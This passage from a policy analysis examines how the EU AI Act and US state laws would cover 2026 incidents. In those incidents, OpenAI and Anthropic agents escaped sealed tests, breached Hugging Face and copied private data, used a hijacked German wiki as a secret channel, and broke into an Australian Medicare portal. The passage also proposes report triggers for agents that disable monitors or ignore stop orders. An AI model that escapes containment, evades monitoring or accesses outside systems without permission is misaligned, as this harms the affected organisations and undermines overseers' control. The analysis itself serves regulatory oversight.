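In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude that EU law required a report of the Hugging Face breach but may not require one for future incidents. In *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, Küsters thinks that even this breach probably fell outside the reporting duty. The Act excludes testing before a model reaches the market, and in Küsters' view Article 55 applies only to developers of models already on the market. The model that did most of the damage was an internal prototype, which OpenAI (2026) said it had never meant to release.

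One reply is that *Recital 115* of the EU AI Act calls for a report when "the development or use of the model" causes a serious incident, and this was plainly development. But a recital can't create a duty. Another reply is that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions. MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, notes that it is unclear how this limit applies when a model escapes a supposedly sealed test and affects real systems. OpenAI could argue that it never chose to test anything on Hugging Face, and Hugging Face could respond that the model still reached its real servers.

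The third reply, which concerns a second model, is more convincing. Agents based on GPT-5.6 Sol also took part and copied private data from Hugging Face into a public dataset. OpenAI's first disclosure described only the other model as pre-release. If GPT-5.6 Sol was on the EU market, the exemption for unreleased models would not excuse OpenAI from reporting its actions.

Together, these points make a fairly good case that OpenAI had a duty to report, particularly since it had signed the Code. But the case depends on chance details. If the prototype had acted alone and read only code, with no personal data nearby, OpenAI might have had no duty to report the same attack.

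OpenAI reported the breach to the AI Office, but Fischer and Presta write that the Office found the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. By October the EU was also investigating Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organisations, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026).

### The German wiki and the Medicare portal

Two other cases from 2026 involved less damage, and the definitions fit them even less well.

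In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to each other. They left about 18,000 posts, according to TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. Outside researchers found the posts, and OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September. The agents stole nothing, and nobody has shown that they caused measurable harm.

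None of the four harms in the EU Act fits these facts. The Code's category of cybersecurity breaches might, but posting on a neglected website is a weak example of a serious breach. Under the state definition, a secret channel could count as a way around monitoring, but someone would still have to show deception and an increase in catastrophic risk. Yet a supervisor would have had good reason to want a report of the incident, because the agents had found a way to coordinate that their developer did not intend, and in July other agents used the same kind of channel to attack a company.

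It is unclear whether OpenAI formally reported the wiki. TNW says that a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving an incident report but would not give its date. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, published on 18 September, says that OpenAI had not reported the case. The two outlets may define a report differently. If the Commission received one in September, it came months after the event. Without the date, outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI met the standard of "without undue delay". It is also hard to say which of the Code's deadlines applied to a case with no clear harm.

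Euractiv also reports that OpenAI filed no formal report about agents that targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. The independent researchers who revealed the activity said the agents had looked for ways to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the site for harmless tasks. Euractiv infers that the company may be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

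In June an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Fischer and Presta write that OpenAI waited a month after discovering the breach to tell the Australian government, and then sent an email to a general public inbox. The government learned of it in September. OpenAI apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before finishing its own investigation.

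The infrastructure clause in the EU Act would not apply to an AI agent's breach of a government statistics portal, because such a portal can fail without anyone losing medical care. The Code's five-day deadline fits better if the breach was serious, although the Code mainly addresses risks to the EU. The state laws may not cover the breach, because no one was injured and an agent that breaks into someone else's portal has not necessarily deceived its own developer.

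Even a perfect report might not have helped Australia, because the incident rules in the Code and the state laws generally direct reports to their own supervisors and do not require the developer to notify the victim. If OpenAI had reported to the EU's AI Office within five days, the Australian government would still have depended on that office or OpenAI to warn it.

### Harm, near misses and unexpected behaviour

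According to Fischer and Presta, no breakout so far has clearly met the state definition. This means that none of them killed anyone, but also that the laws could have left state supervisors without mandatory reports on the year's most informative events.

Regulators have sensible reasons to require reports only after harm occurs. People can usually agree on whether someone has died or a water supply has failed, but labelling an incident "deception" can lead to long arguments about what the model meant to do. Waiting for harm also keeps the number of reports manageable. If a company's agents perform 100,000 tasks a day and cheat on 0.8% of them, the company will have 292,000 cases to report each year. At ten minutes per case, a supervisor would need about 27 full-time staff to read the reports from that one company, and they could easily miss the few that mattered.

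But a trigger based on severe harm gives a supervisor the least information when it needs it most. The public would hear about a blackout that killed 60 people even without a reporting law. Arnold and Llerena also find the state rules circular, because a report is supposed to prompt an in-depth investigation, but a developer may have to do that investigation first to know whether the incident must be reported.

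In safety research, a near miss is an event that could have caused harm but didn't. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) includes near misses in its working definition of an incident. The paper reviews reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare.

The EU Code defines a near miss as a situation in which a serious incident could have happened but did not. Developers must take near misses into account when they assess risks, and must include data on any related near misses when they report a serious incident. They do not have to report a near miss on its own. The definition does not specify how close an event must come to being a serious incident. For example, an agent that reached the internet from a sealed test could have attacked a power station, but the same is true of nearly any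 capable agent with a network connection.

A law can also name specific behaviours that must be reported. The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require reports of an AI model sabotaging a shutdown instruction or hiding its actions from monitoring, and of events that cause at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It excludes anything that happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing", as *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* explains. The bill's sponsors cite the Hugging Face breach as an example of the danger, but read literally, the bill would not have required a report of it, because the breach happened during a structured test. The state laws handle this better because they exclude only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour.

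A Chinese regulation from August 2023 requires providers of generative AI services to tell the government about illegal content and to give users a way to report problems. Because the duty to notify the government depends on content, it would cover a chatbot that produced a banned text, but it is poorly suited to an agent that secretly copied itself to another machine. Wei and Heim found that, as of July 2025, only China and the EU had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI.

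Arnold and Llerena would require reports of whatever is most likely to change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Their candidates include unexpected events, signs of advanced ability in areas such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Their proposal would have covered all three OpenAI cases. But "unexpected" depends on what the company expected. A developer that had already seen its agents cheat many times could truthfully say it expected the next case, even if the public had never heard of any of them. Arnold and Llerena want agencies to be able to write and revise the detailed rules, partly because a type of event becomes less worth reporting once everyone understands it.

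A supervisor could make the trigger more concrete by tying it to boundaries that a developer has already set. It might require a short notice within five days whenever an agent does one of the following:

- gains access to a system outside the company without permission;
- gets out of an environment that was supposed to be sealed;
- alters or disables the tools that monitor it;
- keeps working after someone has told it to stop.

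A developer could check its records for these events without deciding what the model intended or how much the risk of catastrophe had risen. Ordinary shortcuts on coding tasks would not qualify, which would exclude most of the 292,000 cases. It could combine similar events in one notice, as the Code already allows for serious incidents.

Under this rule, the sighting of agents on the internet in late May would have triggered a notice by early June, more than a month before the Hugging Face breach. The notice might not have prevented anything, since OpenAI's own staff looked at an alert on 27 June and let the test continue, and an official in Brussels with a two-line notice would have known less than they did. But it would have given the supervisor a reason to ask how the agents had got out, and OpenAI would have had to find out.

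A wider trigger, such as a duty to report on internal use, could also make companies less willing to look for problems, especially if each report leads to bad publicity or a fine. Wei and Heim found that reporting systems rarely succeed at both teaching an industry about its mistakes and punishing those responsible, because fear of punishment discourages people from reporting. They suggest a separate system for each purpose. The US aviation regulator, for instance, runs at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of workers, from pilots to air traffic controllers.

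Under the EU's Code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, but it goes to the AI Office, which is part of the same Commission that can fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. As a compromise, regulators could keep prompt notices of near misses confidential and exclude them from any calculation of fines, while still penalising companies that hide near misses. Arnold and Llerena's milder proposal would let companies combine and anonymise reports of less urgent events and send them periodically.

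These triggers don't help if the developer never notices the event. Outsiders discovered both the wiki and the RubyGems activity. The Code requires developers to check sources such as media reports, research papers and social media posts for incidents, and to tell users and other companies about any channels for reporting incidents directly. California's Office of Emergency Services must accept reports from the public as well as from developers. An outsider can report 18,000 strange posts on an abandoned website, but only the developer has the logs that show which model wrote them.

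## Checking what developers report

Developers hold most of the logs, so a supervisor has to decide how far to trust their reports. A report can mislead without containing a lie, because the developer may have tested the model badly, left out an unfavorable result, or fully followed its own rules even though they were too weak.

The developer of Heron, the invented model from the earlier timeline of reports to the EU and the states, says that the model got through a simulated utility network in 5% of attempts. A supervisor could ask for the test records, repeat the test, rely on an auditor, or hope that an employee speaks up if the figure is wrong.

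### Information requests and evaluations in the EU

The European Commission says that the AI Office's first choice is to hold informal "technical compliance dialogues" with developers, and that the Office may use its formal powers where these are not enough.

Article 91 of the AI Act lets the Commission demand the documents that a developer must keep, along with any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission must state the purpose of the request, set a deadline and mention the fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. For Heron, the Office could ask how many attempts lay behind the 5% and how much computing power the model had for each one. One success in 20 attempts would be much weaker evidence than 50 in 1,000. But a request can only obtain information the company already has, so if nobody there tried the test with better tools, no document will show how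 Heron would have done.

The Office can run its own tests under Article 92, after consulting the AI Board. It may do so if the information it has gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks, particularly after a formal alert from the Scientific Panel. The systemic-risk ground could cover almost any frontier model on the EU market, but the Act does not require the Office to test any of them.

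How well a regulator can test a model depends on how much access it has. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), adopted in July, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off any logging of what the testers do, since the developer could otherwise read the test questions and train its next model on them.

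Suppose the Office makes 100 attempts with Heron and 15 succeed. If the true rate under the same conditions were 5%, 15 or more successes would occur less than once in 1,000 such tests, so the company's figure was almost certainly too low. The company may still have reported its results honestly, because with a true rate of 15%, a tester who made only 20 attempts would see one success or none about 18% of the time.

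An evaluation like this is more useful for assessing the risk of cyber offence than the risk of loss of control. It measures what Heron can do, but the Office would have to request the company's records or inspect its infrastructure to learn what permissions the agents have and how humans oversee them.

If the results are bad, Article 93 allows the Commission to request safeguards, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. Oddly, the provision on ordinary compliance measures mentions Articles 53 and 54 but not Article 55, which contains the systemic-risk duties. The Commission can request safeguards against a systemic risk only after its own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so on a literal reading it would have to test Heron first, even if the company's documents already showed the problem.

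The implementing regulation lets the Commission order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if it finds an apparent breach and there is an urgent risk of serious damage. Article 93 doesn't mention interim measures, so a company might argue in court that an implementing regulation cannot create them.

### Fines

| Law | Ways to check a report | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
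| EU AI Act | Information requests (Article 91), evaluations and model access (Article 92) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Article 101) |
| California SB 53 | Review of incident reports; investigation by the attorney general | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Rules and extra reporting requirements; investigation by the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
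| Illinois SB 315 | Annual independent audits from 2028; investigation by the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one |

Fines make it riskier to give a supervisor a bad answer, but they don't establish anything about the model itself. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine a developer that intentionally or negligently breaks the Act's rules, gives misleading information, refuses access to its model or ignores a measure the Commission has requested. The Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to reply. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

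The Commission generally has five years after the conduct ends to impose a fine. Each information request restarts that period, up to ten years in total. The time limit matters because evidence about a model may emerge long after its release. Dunya News' *EU tech chief Virkkunen says AI rules can tackle rogue systems* (2026), a Reuters story, gives the maximum fine as 7% of turnover, but that maximum applies to AI practices that the Act bans outright.

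The EU can fine developers far more than the states can. For a developer with $40 billion in annual revenue, the EU maximum would be $1.2 billion, while a $1 million state penalty equals about 13 minutes of revenue. Bad publicity might cost the company more, and a court could treat several missed reports as separate violations, but the state penalties alone would hardly change the plans of a company that size.

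### The first requests, August to November 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Mätzler's firm, which represents developers in the EU, had found the Office very cooperative until then.

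Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Euractiv in *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* that the Commission had asked developers how they prevent people, or an AI, from stealing a model. It also asked how much access they give external evaluators, what they do with safety recommendations from outside, and how they monitor models after release. Virkkunen did not name the companies but later confirmed that some were Chinese. Reuters says that more than 30 companies received questions about safety and security, while Euractiv says that the 30 or more requests concerned copyright and that the safety questions went to some of the most advanced developers.

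These were mostly questions about procedures. A company could describe its security in detail without revealing how often its agents had got past it.

OpenAI and Anthropic voluntarily gave the Office documents about the summer's breaches. The Office judged the documents insufficient and sent both companies formal requests, according to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), which relies on reporting by Euronews. The Scientific Panel contributed questions. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* says that the companies had to describe all instances in which their models had breached containment, state whether the EU was affected, and explain what they had changed since.

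The word "all" makes this request broader than the duty to report incidents. An agent that escaped a sealed test and did no damage probably wouldn't count as a serious incident, but it would belong in the answer. If OpenAI or Anthropic negligently left out such a case, the Commission could fine the company for an incomplete answer, even if the company never had a duty to report the case. The companies might make the argument, so far untested in court, that the Act does not cover research models at all, so the Commission could not claim to be assessing compliance with it.

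On 23 November, the Office briefed the panel on its first enforcement actions. By early December, the Commission had not announced a finding, an order or a fine against either company. Two months is a short time for an investigation of this kind, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence of how it will end.

### Staff and access to models

The AI Office has 145 staff in six teams, a Commission official told Soares (2026) for *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Of these, 38 work on AI safety and 34 on regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more people to handle enforcement, but hiring them depends on the EU's 2027 budget. Counts of the safety unit vary a little. The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* puts the unit that evaluates frontier models at 36. In June, Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff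 members of European Commission’s AI Office* reported a reply in which Virkkunen put the safety unit at over 40.

All of these figures are small for the work involved. If ten companies each have to manage the Code's four mandatory risks, the safety team has about one person for each risk at each company. That person would have to read the company's framework and Model Reports, follow up incidents and perhaps repeat some of the tests. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI estimates that only about 35 people at the Office work on enforcement. She wants the Office to concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models, and with so few staff it probably has little choice.

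The Scientific Panel adds expertise but not full-time staff. Its 60 members serve for 24 months in a personal capacity, and most work at universities, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. They can alert the Office to systemic risks and advise it on how to evaluate models, and the Commission can appoint them to do an evaluation.

The experts' independence may sometimes be a problem. When the Commission appoints an expert, it must consider any contracts the expert had with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months. Few people know how to test a frontier model for deception or sabotage, and many of them work at organisations that test models for the developers. For example, the panel includes Charlotte Stix of Apollo Research and Hjalmar Wijk of METR. A contract does not automatically disqualify an expert, but if the Commission applied the criterion strictly,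 it could exclude some of the people best able to do the work.

The Office and its external evaluators also struggled to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos, in the months before August, The Next Web reports. Anthropic did offer access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The Office can now compel access, but it still needs the resources to use it. Even an open-weight model, which anyone can download, may be too large for an ordinary laboratory to run. Kimi K3, a Chinese model with 2.8 trillion parameters, would need about 2.8 terabytes of memory at one byte per parameter.

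### What the states can do with a report

California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports that developers send it. It can pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). From 2027 the office must also publish a yearly summary of incidents, without naming the companies. SB 53 does not give the office power to demand a developer's logs or to test a model.

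The office's power to share reports may therefore be its most useful. If a developer reported that an agent had deceived its monitors while working on power-grid software, the office could send the report to CAISI, the federal testing centre, whose staff know how to examine such a model. CAISI would still need the developer's cooperation.

The attorney general can investigate further and go to court. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a developer that knew Heron's success rate was 15% but published 5% could face a penalty. But the attorney general would first need a reason to suspect the figure, and nobody in the state government has the job of repeating the test.

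New York's office can do more, because its rules could require developers to report the number of attempts and the test conditions with every result. This would make weak evidence easier to recognise. The office doesn't begin this work until January 2027, so it is too early to know how it will use this power.

In Illinois, the attorney general receives incident reports directly and can seek a penalty without waiting for a referral. According to Carahsoft's *Illinois Policy SB 315* (2026), the attorney general and the emergency-management agency must publish their first annual report on incidents and safety developments by January 2029. The agency can charge large developers fees to cover the cost of administering the law. It could use the fees to hire technical staff, but the law relies mainly on outside auditors to inspect the companies.

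### Whistleblowers and complaints

An employee may know about a problem before any regulator knows what to ask. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower tool, a complaint tool and a reporting channel for companies that build products on other developers' models, Mätzler writes. If the Commission opens proceedings because of a formal complaint from such a company, it must hear the company's views before closing the proceedings.

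Illinois prohibits developers from retaliating against covered employees who disclose violations and requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel. California has similar rules, but SB 53 protects only employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. It might not cover an engineer who maintains the computing cluster and notices strange traffic from an agent. The state's general whistleblower law protects other employees who report a breach of the law.

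Employees can report only what they see and understand. The OpenAI staff who dealt with the crash of the agents' message board in July did not know what the board was, so even a perfect whistleblower channel would not have helped them report it. One person's account can also be mistaken or incomplete, so it is mainly useful to a supervisor as a lead. For example, if an employee said the 5% came from an older version of Heron, the AI Office could request the records for the newer one.

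### Illinois's annual audits

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year. A company that becomes a large developer later will have 90 days before the duty begins. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as part of a broader move away from relying on what companies write about themselves.

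According to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law and assesses the internal controls it uses to do so. The auditor must follow generally accepted auditing standards and have technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain each deviation and recommend improvements. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a redacted copy with a summary and send the report to the agency and the attorney general. A developer that skips the audit faces the same penalties as one that hides an incident.

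Accountants have long-established standards for checking a company's accounts, but auditors have no comparable standard for checking whether a company has controlled a deceptive model. The first auditors will have to invent much of their method. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. An annual contract would always fall within the 12-month period that the European Commission considers, so a firm that audited a developer for Illinois might find it hard to evaluate that developer's models for the EU.

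An auditor can check whether a company followed its framework and whether the framework keeps the risk acceptable. Illinois audits mainly cover the first. Suppose Heron's developer promises in its framework to run 20 attempts on the simulated utility network and to add safeguards if more than half succeed. Nine succeed, and the company releases the model without adding safeguards. The auditor finds that the company complied, because it ran the test, the results were counted correctly and it did what it had promised.

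But nine out of 20 is 45%, and a real attacker could try more than once. A clean audit doesn't show that the threshold of one half is acceptable, because that depends on the harm the town could suffer. The auditor might recommend a lower threshold, but the law sets no level that would make the existing one a violation.

Checking compliance is still useful because companies under pressure to release a model do skip steps, and a supervisor with no technical staff cannot detect this. If an auditor found that a company had run only five of the 20 attempts it promised, the attorney general would have specific evidence to take to court. But to judge whether the framework is adequate, an auditor would need a standard from outside the company, such as a limit set by a public authority.

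### METR's reviews of Anthropic

METR's work on Anthropic in November 2026 came closer to the second question. METR examined whether the company had described its own situation accurately, not whether it had complied with a law.

In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR used internal company data to estimate how fast Anthropic's models were improving. It found that they were improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and concluded that the report had understated this acceleration. Five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic disclosed that it had met its own threshold for AI research.

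An auditor who checked only whether Anthropic had published a risk report on time would have missed the understatement. METR could find it because it had seen data that outsiders normally don't see and was willing to disagree with Anthropic's interpretation. METR's estimate is still limited, because a model can improve quickly at tasks with clear instructions and a checkable answer but more slowly at choosing which research to do. A doubling on METR's measure is therefore not necessarily a doubling under Anthropic's policy.

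The public cannot check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said this evidence could help other developers move faster. That concern is reasonable, because if a chart showed which methods had sped up the research, rivals could copy them and add to the risk that the review was meant to measure. But redaction also protects a company's commercial secrets and can spare it embarrassment, and readers of the redacted text can't tell which motive applied to a particular passage.

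Outside readers know METR's conclusion but have to trust its judgement on the most important evidence. METR also depended on Anthropic for access. A company could decline further reviews if it disliked the first, and might never agree to one if it had more to hide.

As a supervisor, the AI Office could solve part of this problem. It could request the unredacted version from any developer whose models are on the EU market, as long as it needed the evidence to assess compliance. It could then publish a short statement on whether the redacted evidence supported the reviewer's conclusion. Readers would no longer have to rely on an arrangement between the company and a reviewer it had invited.

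### Compulsory government testing

By late 2026, some AI companies were asking for government tests that they themselves would have to undergo. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Companies would still run their own tests, qualified third parties would check them, and scrutiny would increase with the risk. Microsoft also wants governments to set graduated limits on AI systems that do AI research by themselves, and to have the authority, established in advance, to restrict a dangerous developer's access to computing power.

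In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposes a law that goes further in some respects. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. It would also impose a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

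Testing before release would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, because most of the damage came from an unreleased prototype. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the agents on the internet in May and could have asked why the tests were still running. On this point, Amodei's proposal fits the events of 2026 better than testing at release. It is also more intrusive, because the evaluators would see unreleased work that competitors and foreign spies want.

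Both companies have something to gain. Microsoft develops its own models, has invested billions in OpenAI and sells cloud computing and security products. Its paper recommends giving every AI agent a distinct identity and limited permissions, which Microsoft's customers already pay it to manage. Anthropic was preparing to go public when Amodei's proposal appeared, and it has said it cannot commit to following its safety recommendations unilaterally. A law would impose similar limits on its competitors.

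David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", as Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026). The term describes an industry that gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. One version of the charge is that large companies can afford to welcome rules that would ruin small ones. If testing cost every developer $20 million a year, for example, it would take 0.05% of revenue from a company with $40 billion in sales and 20% from one with $100 million.

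This version is not very convincing against tests that apply only to the most advanced models, because few companies with $100 million in sales can afford to train them. Amodei's waiting period would also apply first to the company with the strongest model, which could well be Anthropic, and would give its rivals up to 90 days to catch up.

The charge is more serious when it concerns who designs the tests. Microsoft wants governments to build on emerging industry standards and involve industry experts from the start, but to keep authority over requirements and important decisions. A supervisor with only a few dozen specialists might adopt a leading developer's benchmark because it had nothing better. That developer's models would tend to do well on the test, and everyone might overlook dangers the developer had not thought of. A government could reduce this risk by writing its own test questions,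 keeping them secret and paying for the evaluations from a fee on all large developers, so that no evaluator depended on a single company.

Sacks's objection does not show that voluntary testing is enough. A developer can withdraw from voluntary testing when a result threatens a profitable release, which is when the test matters most. There is a good case for compulsory tests at the frontier, even though some of the people who propose them would benefit. But if a government tester found that Heron broke into the simulated utility in 15% of attempts, someone would still have to decide whether that rate was too high, and Microsoft leaves governments to set that standard.
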